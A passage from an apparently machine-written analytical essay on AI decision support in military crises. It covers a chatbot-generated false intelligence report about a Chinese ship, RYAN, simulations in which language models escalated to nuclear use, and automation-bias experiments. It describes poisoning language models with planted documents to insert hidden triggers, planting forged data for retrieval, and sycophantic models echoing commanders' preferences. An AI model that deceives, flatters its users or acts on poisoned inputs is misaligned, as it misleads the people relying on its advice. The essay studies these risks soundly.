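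These gains are largest for targets that move. The attackers could have spent another week checking a building beside a naval base and lost little except surprise, which has some value because an enemy who expects an attack can empty a base. The number of targets struck does not measure how large any of these gains were. Iran's daily missile fire, compared with the launchers it had left, would be a better measure.

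Several of these explanations could be true at once, and each implies different evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Fast targeting damaged the strategy | Staff approved strikes that their slower procedures used to reject, and those strikes changed what Iran, Hamas or allied governments did |
| The aims were out of reach | Slower campaigns with the same aims, against similar opponents, failed about as often |
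| Political leaders accepted the risk | Briefings before the war warned clearly of a closure of Hormuz, and the leaders went ahead |
| The opponent would have acted anyway | Iran's plans called for restricting the strait in any major war, however many targets its enemies hit |

For Iran, the most useful document would be the last assessment of Hormuz that commanders received before 28 February. If Srivatsan is right, it gave a closure a very low probability and included the scenario that occurred only in an annex. If the warning was on the first page, the software did not obscure it, and the explanation is in how people responded to what they read.

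## Can automated advice push a crisis towards war?

The missiles hit the school in Minab after a war had begun, but bad advice can matter even more in a crisis, when two states are still deciding whether to fight. Software could push them towards war by reporting a threat that does not exist, by speeding up both sides' responses until leaders have no time to talk, or by recommending force too readily. False reports have already happened, but almost all the evidence on language models as crisis advisers comes from simulations.

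### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An intelligence report had wrongly said that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

The error began when an analyst in a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and produced the conclusion about nuclear components, according to Hindustan Times. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that the report was formatted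 like any other, so commanders had no obvious reason to doubt it.

Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked at the report more closely. They discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation.

All of this rests on anonymous sources. Four told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship, and two described the boarding party and the aircraft, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. CNN could not determine what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not specify the ship's destination, although some later accounts say the components were going to Iran. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions,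 and the other outlets repeat CNN's story without sources of their own.

One source said that the report "almost started a war". According to The Maritime Executive, a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, and might have led to a wider conflict in the wrong circumstances. An earlier case supports this more cautious view. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks, until Saudi inspectors with American advisers searched it in port and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed search in a Saudi port, though it would not necessarily have led to war either.

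The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without a chatbot. In 2026 the software probably made it easier for one person to get a false claim into a finished report. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, some of CNN's sources said that AI had put analysts under pressure to produce intelligence faster, and that young analysts in particular were likely to trust the tools too readily. One source also said it was not the first such error in the intelligence services.

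The check worked, but only after the aircraft had taken off, and nobody has publicly explained what prompted it. If a rule requires officials to trace the evidence before any boarding, they should catch the next false report too, but they may miss it if this check happened only because one officer was suspicious. Sources familiar with the systems told CNN that the government has no single standard for verifying what AI tools produce.

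Even a correct report of what was on board would not have settled the main question for commanders, which was whether seizing it was worth a confrontation with China in the middle of another war.

### RYAN and the search for a surprise attack

The Soviet Union had a more systematic problem with false warnings in the early 1980s. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, feared that the United States was planning a surprise nuclear strike. In 1981 he launched a programme called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, and ordered intelligence officers abroad to watch for signs of preparation, including lights on late at night in ministries, unusual movements by officials and blood drives.

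Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, later said that many officers abroad did not believe an attack was coming but reported worrying signs because Moscow had asked for them. By his account, Moscow then took the reports as confirmation and asked for more. This feedback loop was much like the one in the Oakland policing study.

The Soviet Union automated part of its analysis. According to a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the White House, the KGB had a computer model that compared Soviet and American power using about 40,000 weighted factors. The model fixed the United States at 100, and the KGB considered a Soviet score of 60 safe. By 1984 the score was 45. The model measured relative strength, which is a poor guide to whether Washington intended to attack. Even if the score was accurate about Soviet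 weakness, it could have encouraged an unfounded fear of an American attack.

In the Chinese ship case, a single claim was false. Most of the observations that officers collected for RYAN could have been true; the ministry windows, for example, really were lit. Moscow misinterpreted the observations, and checking each one would not have revealed the mistake.

The most dangerous moment may have been in November 1983, when NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, learned of this and advised against raising the American alert in response. The 1990 review concluded that the United States might unknowingly have put relations on a hair trigger. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) argues that Soviet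 leaders never came close to ordering an attack. RYAN is therefore good evidence that a warning programme can reinforce its own alarm, but whether this nearly caused a war is disputed.

Weeks earlier, in September, Soviet satellites had reported five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that ground radar had shown nothing. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov could doubt the report without knowing what was wrong with the system, because such an attack made no sense as an American strategy. That kind of check is harder to apply to a report about a ship's cargo, which can be false but plausible.

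### Planted data

CNN's sources described the error about the Chinese ship as a hallucination, the usual term for a false statement that a language model generates by itself. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone planted it. But someone who wanted a clash between the United States and China could try to cause such an error deliberately. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that the armed forces' growing dependence on decision support makes the data behind it a more attractive target, and that attackers can use AI to produce forged documents and synthetic images.

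An attacker can corrupt either the data a model learns from or the material it reads when answering a question. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on the training data. About 250 planted documents were enough to insert a hidden fault into models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which made them produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. Analysts would notice gibberish at once, and teaching a model to make a believable false accusation about one ship would probably be harder.

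An attacker can plant material for a model to read without having access to its training. Suppose an attacker posts a forged cargo document on a shipping website, and two other sites copy it. A chatbot that searches public sources finds all three. If an intercepted conversation mentions the same ship, the forgery may also seem to explain an ambiguous phrase in the conversation. Mixing public with secret data makes a system more useful, but it also lets outsiders influence conclusions that appear to come from secret intelligence.

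Suppose, for illustration, that one suspicious ship in 1,000 carries nuclear components, and that such a document is 20 times as likely to exist for a guilty ship as for an innocent one. One document raises the probability of guilt from 0.1% to about 2%. An analyst or a program that treats the three copies as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 20 three times and arrives at about 89%. The correct figure is still 2% at most, because the second and third copies add no evidence. It would be lower if the analyst knew that someone was forging such documents.

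A state that plants false data could escalate a crisis without wanting a war. It might plant false targets only to make an opponent waste missiles, without knowing which other systems will read the same data. Homeland Security News Wire describes this risk, but offers no confirmed case in which planted data misled a military decision support system. Deception is also much older than such software, and forged documents can fool human analysts too.

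### When both sides respond quickly

True reports can also lead to war if two sides keep responding to each other. Suppose each state answers the other's latest military move with one that is 20% stronger. If the first move has a strength of 1 and fighting begins at 10, the 13th response starts the fighting. If each response takes 12 hours, leaders have six and a half days to stop. If each takes ten minutes, they have two hours and ten minutes, which may not be enough to arrange a telephone call and agree on anything.

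In this example, the crisis escalates because each move is 20% stronger than the last, and speed only determines how long that takes. If each move were 10% weaker than the last, the crisis would fade at any speed. Fast responses can also cause escalation themselves if a state, lacking time to discover that the other side's move was an accident, answers something it would otherwise have ignored. Perroots could recommend doing nothing in 1983 because no system had already raised the American alert.

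*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020), a report for the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia. Players represented the United States, China, Japan and the two Koreas, all of which had autonomous military systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals between opponents, especially signals meant to calm a crisis.

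This was a single game, and different players might have kept tighter control of their systems. It also involved machines that could act on their own, so the result applies to decision support mainly where human approval has become a formality lasting a few seconds.

People who worry about fast escalation often cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 9% and regained most of it within an hour. According to the official report by two American regulators, a fund company's program was selling 75,000 contracts linked to share prices, worth about $4.1 billion. It sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then passed them back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they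 traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

The program used trading volume as a proxy for the number of willing buyers, and the proxy failed because the traders were mostly selling to each other. No single program was instructed to crash the market. Two states' systems could similarly follow their own rules and together produce an outcome that neither government wanted. American prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash through deception, by placing large orders that he intended to cancel.

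The flash crash differs from a crisis between states in how it ended. The exchange automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. No authority can impose a pause on both states in a crisis, and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards. On the other hand, the traders' programs completed thousands of transactions without human approval, while governments can decline to respond. The flash crash shows that automated systems can amplify each other's actions, but not how likely that is between armed forces.

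Quick analysis can also make a crisis safer. Suppose leaders have 15 minutes to decide how to respond to a missile warning, and analysts need 10 of those minutes to check the warning. Software that completes the same check in two minutes gives the leaders 13 minutes to think instead of five. The leaders lose this extra time if they shorten the deadline because the software is faster.

### Early tests of language models

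*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large tests of language models in simulated crises. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, an untuned version of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each run, one of these models controlled all eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, and a separate model described the consequences. Every turn, each country chose from 27 actions, which ranged from negotiations to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios. One scenario started with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no particular incident.

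"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" simulated conflicts between countries run by language models. It scored escalation by giving 60 points for a nuclear attack, 28 for other violent escalation and −2 for a peaceful step such as opening talks. All five models escalated to some degree, at times that were hard to predict. Countries often built up their arms in response to each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The untuned version of GPT-4, which lacked the training that makes a model safer and more helpful, was the most violent and erratic. Different weights would change the scores, but some runs would still have ended in nuclear attacks.

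The study had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better. Rivera and colleagues suggested that the models may have learned from writing on international relations that discusses escalation between states more than de-escalation, but they did not test this explanation. All five models are now obsolete, and the results are best treated as historical.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation with teams drawn from 214 national security experts in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts showed considerable agreement overall but differed significantly on individual actions. The models could be more aggressive, depending on the model and its instructions. The results also changed when a model had to simulate a discussion among the players before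 deciding for the team.

The simulated discussions were poor, and the researchers described a "farcical harmony" among the players. Describing all the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the decisions. If a staff had asked such a model how a cautious enemy leader and a reckless one would respond, it could therefore have received much the same answer for both.

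*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) tested what leads a model to recommend force. It used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a situation at once to measure how much each one matters. Chupilkin gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 640 short descriptions of a possible military intervention, ran each description 100 times, and recorded whether the model's answer was to intervene. Strong public support at home and a high chance of success had the largest effects. Military deaths, civilian deaths, international condemnation and economic damage all made intervention less likely, but each had about half as much influence.

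The pattern was similar across the companies' models. There is no human benchmark to compare it with, and many elected leaders might give public support just as much weight. The descriptions also stated in advance how many people would die and which countries would object. In a real crisis, somebody would first have to predict these effects, which automated analysis tends to miss.

### Payne's nuclear crises

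In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in seven kinds of crisis, such as a dispute over resources or a threat to a regime's survival. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

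On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each had a hidden value, such as 125 for ordinary nuclear threats, 450 for using tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for the battlefield rather than the enemy's homeland) and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation had a small probability of replacing the chosen action with a more extreme one, and it revealed this only to the side that had the accident.

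Payne reports as percentages how often each model crossed the nuclear thresholds. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so the percentages correspond to the following counts.

| Highest actions reached, out of 14 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear threats or alerts | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 12 | 11 | 9 |
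| Threat of a strategic nuclear attack | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The last row is easy to misread, because only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. An expanded nuclear campaign is still an extreme choice, but it is different from choosing all-out war. Some of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but the main text contradicts them.

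The models never used any of the eight options for making concessions. When they reduced the pressure, which happened in about 7% of choices, they chose a less aggressive action or returned to the starting position. Nuclear threats seldom worked. The opponent lowered its own level of escalation after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four games against the other models, and its escalation typically peaked at a nuclear alert (175 points). With a deadline, it won six of eight games and typically peaked at 900 points. Its opponents had come to predict restraint from it. In one game, Claude held a large lead on turn 11 of 12, treated GPT-5.2's caution as weakness, and lost when GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear attack.

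The deadlines may have had this effect partly because nothing that happened after the last turn could change who had won, so a side facing defeat had little to lose from an extreme move. Real leaders who survive a nuclear strike have to live with its aftermath. The game's rules left out these later consequences, which is the mistake of counting for too short a period. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the study cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' stories.

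The wording of the models' reasoning may worry a commander as much as their choices do. GPT-5.2 described its expanded nuclear campaign as a "controlled but decisive matching move", aimed strictly at military targets in the disputed area. A tired official who read only that summary could mistake several nuclear explosions for a cautious, moderate option.

Payne found that the models predicted their opponents' behaviour fairly well, except when an opponent changed its behaviour under pressure. One apparent failure looks less serious once accidents are taken into account. On what turned out to be the last turn, Gemini predicted a nuclear threat from GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, but an accident escalated it to all-out war. Gemini's prediction of the decision was therefore roughly right, and it could not have predicted the accident.

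### How much the prompt decides

Some of the models' apparent character came from their instructions. In Payne's simulation, the instructions described the leader of one of the two countries as unpredictable, and several of the boasts about unpredictability that he quotes come from a model playing that leader. In the scenarios about a rising power, the instructions said that the opportunity might not come again. The models reasoned this way in every such game, which Payne counts as strong support for a theory of international relations, but they were partly repeating their instructions.

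Instructions alone can't explain the models' behaviour, since different models behaved differently in the same roles. Payne also sees parallels with an earlier tournament he helped to run, in which the previous generation of models played a simple game of cooperation and betrayal. Google's model was ruthless there too, and OpenAI's was cooperative to its own detriment. Each company's training may leave a tendency that lasts from one model to the next. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since Payne's games, and only new tests can show whether they share these tendencies.

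Prompts can also reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) added two simple, non-technical measures to an earlier study's wargame design, and escalation fell substantially throughout the game. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature, because users can manage the problem.

Their result is encouraging, but if a few sentences can make a model more careful, others can make it less careful, and the person who writes them may not notice. For example, an officer who asks for options "before the window closes on Friday" has added a deadline. Chupilkin found that a closing window of opportunity had a reliable effect only in combination with other factors, while in Payne's games GPT-5.2's play changed completely under a deadline. The difference may come from the models or from the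 task, because Chupilkin asked for a single decision, whereas in Payne's games a side that was still behind at the deadline was certain to lose. An army choosing a model can therefore infer little from one good test result about how the model will respond to a differently worded request.

A calmer model is not always a better adviser. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2's restraint encouraged its opponents to press further. Payne interprets this as a failure of deterrence, the attempt to prevent an attack by making clear the harm the attacker would suffer. A scoring system that only rewards less escalation would give its highest score to a model that surrendered immediately.

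### Do people escalate less?

Payne's models used nuclear weapons far more often than real states have. No state has used one in war since 1945. But his scenarios began with both sides in a severe nuclear crisis, and most real disputes never come near one. A fair comparison would require people to face the same scenario under the same rules.

Older wargames give some idea of how leaders might behave in a crisis. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) examined records of American political-military games from the Cold War and found that the players, many of them senior officials and officers, were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But Proud Prophet, a 1983 game involving top American officials, ended in a nuclear exchange that would have killed hundreds of millions of people. Human restraint therefore seems common, but it depends on the scenario and on the plans players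 bring with them.

Lamparth and colleagues ran the only experiment described here in which people and language models played the same crisis. Payne's summary, that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, is stronger than the study's own conclusion. The models tested are also too old to show how today's compare with people. Nobody dies in a game, which could make experts and models alike bolder than they would be in a real crisis.

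### From playing a leader to advising one

Armed forces mostly want language models to draft reports and options, but in nearly all of these experiments the model made the decision. The effect of advice depends on how often people follow it, which none of the simulations measured. Suppose a leader, deciding alone, would escalate in 10% of crises, and a model recommends escalation in 40%. If the leader follows the model half of the time and otherwise decides alone, the rate rises to 25%. If the leader follows it one time in ten, the rate is 13%. A model that recommended escalation in only 2% of crises would lower the rate to 6% for a leader who followed it half of the time.

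A direct test would give some teams of officials a model's advice in a simulated crisis, give other teams the same information without the advice, and compare their decisions. It should include some cases where the model's advice is too soft and others where it is too aggressive. The teams would also need to work under realistic time pressure, because people with five minutes to consider a recommendation may treat it very differently from people with an hour.

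Automated advice may limit leaders' options even if they reject most of what a model recommends. In Payne's games, the models could choose from eight kinds of concession but never chose one. A model with the same tendency that drafts three courses of action for a president may leave out every option in which the country gives something up. The president could then choose the mildest of the three and believe that no gentler course was available. The settlement of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 included a secret American promise to remove missiles from Turkey, the kind of option that would have been missing from such a list.

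## Do commanders correct for what the system leaves out?

The strongest defence of narrow software relies on people to supply what it leaves out. A president who receives three options, none of which includes a concession, can still ask for a fourth. A tool that identifies fuel depots doesn't need information about the neighbouring state if the commander has it. Commanders use the software for predictions, but set the aims and weigh the downsides themselves.

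### Prediction and judgement

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) gives a careful version of this argument. According to Georgia Tech's summary, it divides a decision into four parts: data about a situation, a prediction based on the data, a judgement about which response fits one's goals and values, and an action. In the fuel depot example, the drone images are the data. The prediction is that the building is a depot and that the rebels will run short of fuel without it. The judgement is whether retaking a valley is worth risking war with the neighbour.

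Machine learning has made prediction easier. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that this makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, because predictions are of little use without them, and that people therefore become more important in war. A staff that prepares 40 targets a day instead of 4, for example, must make ten times as many judgements about whether to strike.

However, this defends narrow tools only if armies have both good data and clear judgement, and Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that armies at war may have neither. Data have to suit the question. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines* points out that Tesla's records of people driving electric cars are a poor guide to how soldiers drive tanks. Judgement suffers if political leaders disagree about their aims or keep them vague. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armed forces that adopt AI to become more complex, and their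 opponents to target their data and judgement.

Software could also improve judgement by saving time. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how, "in a perfect world", people could leave technical details to the system and spend more time on strategic choices. But an army can also use the time it saves to prepare more strikes.

*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* objects that the line between machine prediction and human judgement will increasingly blur. It draws on John Boyd's idea of orientation, the mix of experience, culture and new information through which people interpret a situation. Orientation affects what people observe as well as what they decide, so judgement starts before the data arrive.

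A label can combine a prediction with a judgement about which errors are worse. Suppose software estimates the probability that a vehicle is a rocket launcher, and displays the word "launcher" whenever the probability exceeds 50%. That threshold makes sense if hitting a harmless lorry is as bad as letting a launcher escape. If hitting the lorry is four times as bad, the threshold should be 4/(4+1), or 80%. The developer who chose 50% made a moral and strategic judgement, but the commander sees only the word "launcher", which looks like a statement of fact.

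Judgement also depends on prediction. To decide whether the depot is worth the risk, the commander has to estimate how likely the neighbour is to intervene. This may be the hardest prediction in the decision, and if the software doesn't make it, the commander has to, often with less data and time than the analysts had for the depot.

### What the experiments measured

An officer can correct a system's advice by noticing a factual error, such as a dairy identified as a depot. They can also accept that the target is a depot but realise that destroying it could draw a neighbouring state into the conflict. Most of the experimental evidence concerns the first kind of correction.

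Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft, with some of its features hidden. They then received advice attributed to a human analyst or an algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

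When the advice came from an algorithm, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer 20% of the time, compared with 25% of the time for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners tend to distrust algorithms and that people who know a little tend to trust them too much. But changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, so these figures measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them. The drop to 16% is also less certain because few participants scored near the top of the scale for AI background.

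In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the algorithm's advice against a guide to wing and tail shapes.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. In rounds with wrong advice, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task, the estimates were 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, whether a person or an algorithm, as extensively tested.

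Military training may explain why the cadets did better, but the study can't prove it. The public survey took place three years earlier, when people had less experience with AI, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. This conclusion is doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, although the paper describes selecting cases of disagreement. The cadets made 2,360 identifications, 44% of them with an algorithm's advice. About half of those, or roughly 520, would have been in the easier rounds, and the analysis covers 516, nearly all of them. If rounds with agreement were included, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would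 count as having rejected good advice, so the real rate of algorithm aversion could be much lower.

In an Australian experiment, automated advice made no detectable difference to participants' decisions. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 cadets and trainee officers short videos of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers. Participants controlled a simulated gun and were allowed to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some videos carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The participants apparently relied on what they could see for themselves. A small effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 81, and the result may not apply to officers in a headquarters, who often can't see the target.

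*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports the experiment closest to real targeting. It involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of an actual decision support system, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the three researchers, summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were less willing to approve strikes when the information came from software than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if the expected civilian harm was high. More detailed information eliminated this difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

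This result supports part of the case for narrow tools, because participants took a serious consequence into account when the scenario included it. But they didn't have to discover the consequence themselves. The study also measured only approval, so it can't show whether participants who refused a strike decided better than those who approved it.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied features such as the technology's purpose, precision, and the number of civilians killed. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. Trust was about 0.07 higher for intelligence collection than for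 strikes.

Lushenko presents these results as evidence about strategic-level decisions, but the survey measured the trust officers reported, not what they would do. The officers rated a technology whose results they already knew, and they received no recommendation to accept, reject or correct.

None of these five experiments measured whether people notice an important consequence that accurate advice leaves out, and no published experiment appears to have. The key assumption behind the defence of narrow tools is therefore untested. A suitable test would give officers a correct ranking of targets and a separate document, such as a diplomat's report, that mentions a consequence the ranking leaves out. Researchers could compare how often officers raised that consequence with and without the software's ranking. In some trials, the consequence in the document would need to be trivial, so that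 officers could not do well by rejecting everything.

A related mistake, which researchers call an omission error, occurs when people fail to act because the automation gave no alert. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not detect these errors, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

Good software may also make missing consequences harder to notice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A commander whose system has identified depots correctly for six months has good reason to trust its identifications. That trust may carry over to matters the record gives no evidence about, such as how neighbouring states will react.

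### The cost of rejecting good advice

Trusting a system too little can be as deadly as trusting it too much. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement. According to one account of the Minab school strike, commanders there also set aside alerts that the target information needed rechecking.

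An analyst might identify vehicles correctly 80% of the time when software does so 90% of the time. If the analyst overrules the software whenever they disagree, there will be ten more errors per hundred vehicles than if the analyst had always accepted the software's answer. Overruling the software helps only if the analyst can tell which of its recommendations are wrong.

Commanders who distrust a system's advice don't necessarily consider what it leaves out. An officer who dislikes the system's first choice may pick the second depot on its list, two kilometres further along the same border. The officer has shown algorithm aversion but still hasn't considered the neighbouring country. Another officer could accept every identification the software makes and still refuse the strike because of that country. Low automation bias is therefore not a sign that people are correcting for consequences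 the system leaves out.

Explaining the software's reasoning may not solve this, because an explanation usually covers only the evidence the software used. In the Israeli experiment, more detail about the source data made participants as willing to approve strikes proposed by the software as those proposed by human officers. The abstract describes this as more thoughtful evaluation. A complete list of inputs could still help an alert officer, who might ask why it contains nothing from the diplomats. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

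### How software shapes the choice before review

The software influences the decision before a commander reviews its advice. It selects the options, puts them in order, attaches levels of confidence and affects how much time remains.

A missing option is the hardest to restore, because nothing on the screen shows that it is absent. Having many options can also be a problem. Shereshevsky notes that the law of war allows attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and strike every target. He compares a traditional process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with software that produces 50 a day. As the practical limit on finding targets disappears, restraint depends more on commanders deliberately choosing not to attack. Shereshevsky acknowledges that this argument is theoretical, and that armies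 in a bitter war might cause similar destruction without the software.

The order of a list affects how much attention each item gets. A commander with one hour for 40 targets can give each an average of 90 seconds. If the first ten get four minutes each, the other 30 get 40 seconds each. A concern that takes two minutes to recognise might stop a strike on the third target but would probably not stop one on the thirty-third. Shuffling the list would spread the risk more evenly, but it would also take time away from the targets that most need attention.

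Accurate confidence scores can still mislead. Suppose the screen shows "95%" next to a recommendation to destroy the depot. The figure is the probability that the building is a depot, but a hurried reader may take it as the probability that the strike is a good idea. Separate figures for the identification and the neighbour's likely reaction would prevent that confusion. If nobody has estimated the reaction, the display could show that field as blank.

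To correct narrow advice, a commander must know about the missing consequence, notice that the software left it out, have time to consider it and be willing to act on it. If each condition is met 80% of the time, independently of the others, the commander will make the correction in only about 41% of cases. The people who know about the consequence may also not be reviewing the strike. A local unit may know that foreign drivers use the depot, while only a few officials in the capital know about secret talks.

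*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* describes a related dilemma identified by the sociologist Charles Perrow. Complex systems usually need decisions from people on the spot, who understand local problems, but systems whose parts react quickly to one another need central control, because a local mistake can spread before anyone stops it. A fast targeting process in a politically complicated war needs both local decisions and central control.

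Staffs can sometimes correct for what the software misses, as the planners at US Forces Japan did when they rejected every framework the models had drafted. They could do this because they knew the command well and were writing a campaign plan, not approving a strike within minutes.

Denzel, one of those planners, warns that repeating the reminder that "judgment cannot be automated" can make a staff comfortable with relying on the model, even if nobody has changed how they work. He proposes marking where each draft fails, which would also let others check whether anyone exercised judgement.

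### Does the software return the commander's own assumptions?

Srivatsan argues that the software can also weaken the judgement that is supposed to correct it. He describes a loop, which he calls "algorithmic doctrinal reinforcement", in which the software returns planners' assumptions about an opponent to them as the result of a calculation. He adds that language models tend to agree with their users (sycophancy), so a commander who prefers air strikes may receive arguments for them.

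Srivatsan also gives a hypothetical case in which the software misses a campaign made up of small steps. China might combine cyberattacks, trade restrictions and harassment at sea against India. A system that assesses each kind of threat separately could rate every incident below the level that triggers an alarm. The incidents would then appear in three annexes, and nobody would see the overall plan until China had gained the advantage. Human staffs with separate cyber, trade and naval departments could make the same mistake.

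Parts of Srivatsan's argument have some support. In Denzel's account, the models neatly applied standard military doctrine to a command that it did not fit, and he warns that commanders may never notice such a mismatch. In Payne's nuclear games, models repeated ideas from their instructions. But Srivatsan's full loop also requires each accepted recommendation to make the system more confident in the original assumption. That could happen if developers retrain the software on commanders' choices, but he gives no evidence that any armed force does so. Human staffs can also tell leaders what they want to hear, as Soviet intelligence officers did during RYAN.

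The claims about doctrine and sycophancy can also conflict. If a commander wants to ignore doctrine, a model that follows doctrine will recommend against it, while a sycophantic model will recommend what the commander wants. An army could test which tendency its system has by giving it the same facts several times, changing only the commander's stated preference or only the doctrine it receives. If its ranking of options follows the commander's preference, the system is sycophantic. If the ranking changes only with the doctrine, the system is applying the manual, which may sometimes be a useful check on an impulsive commander.

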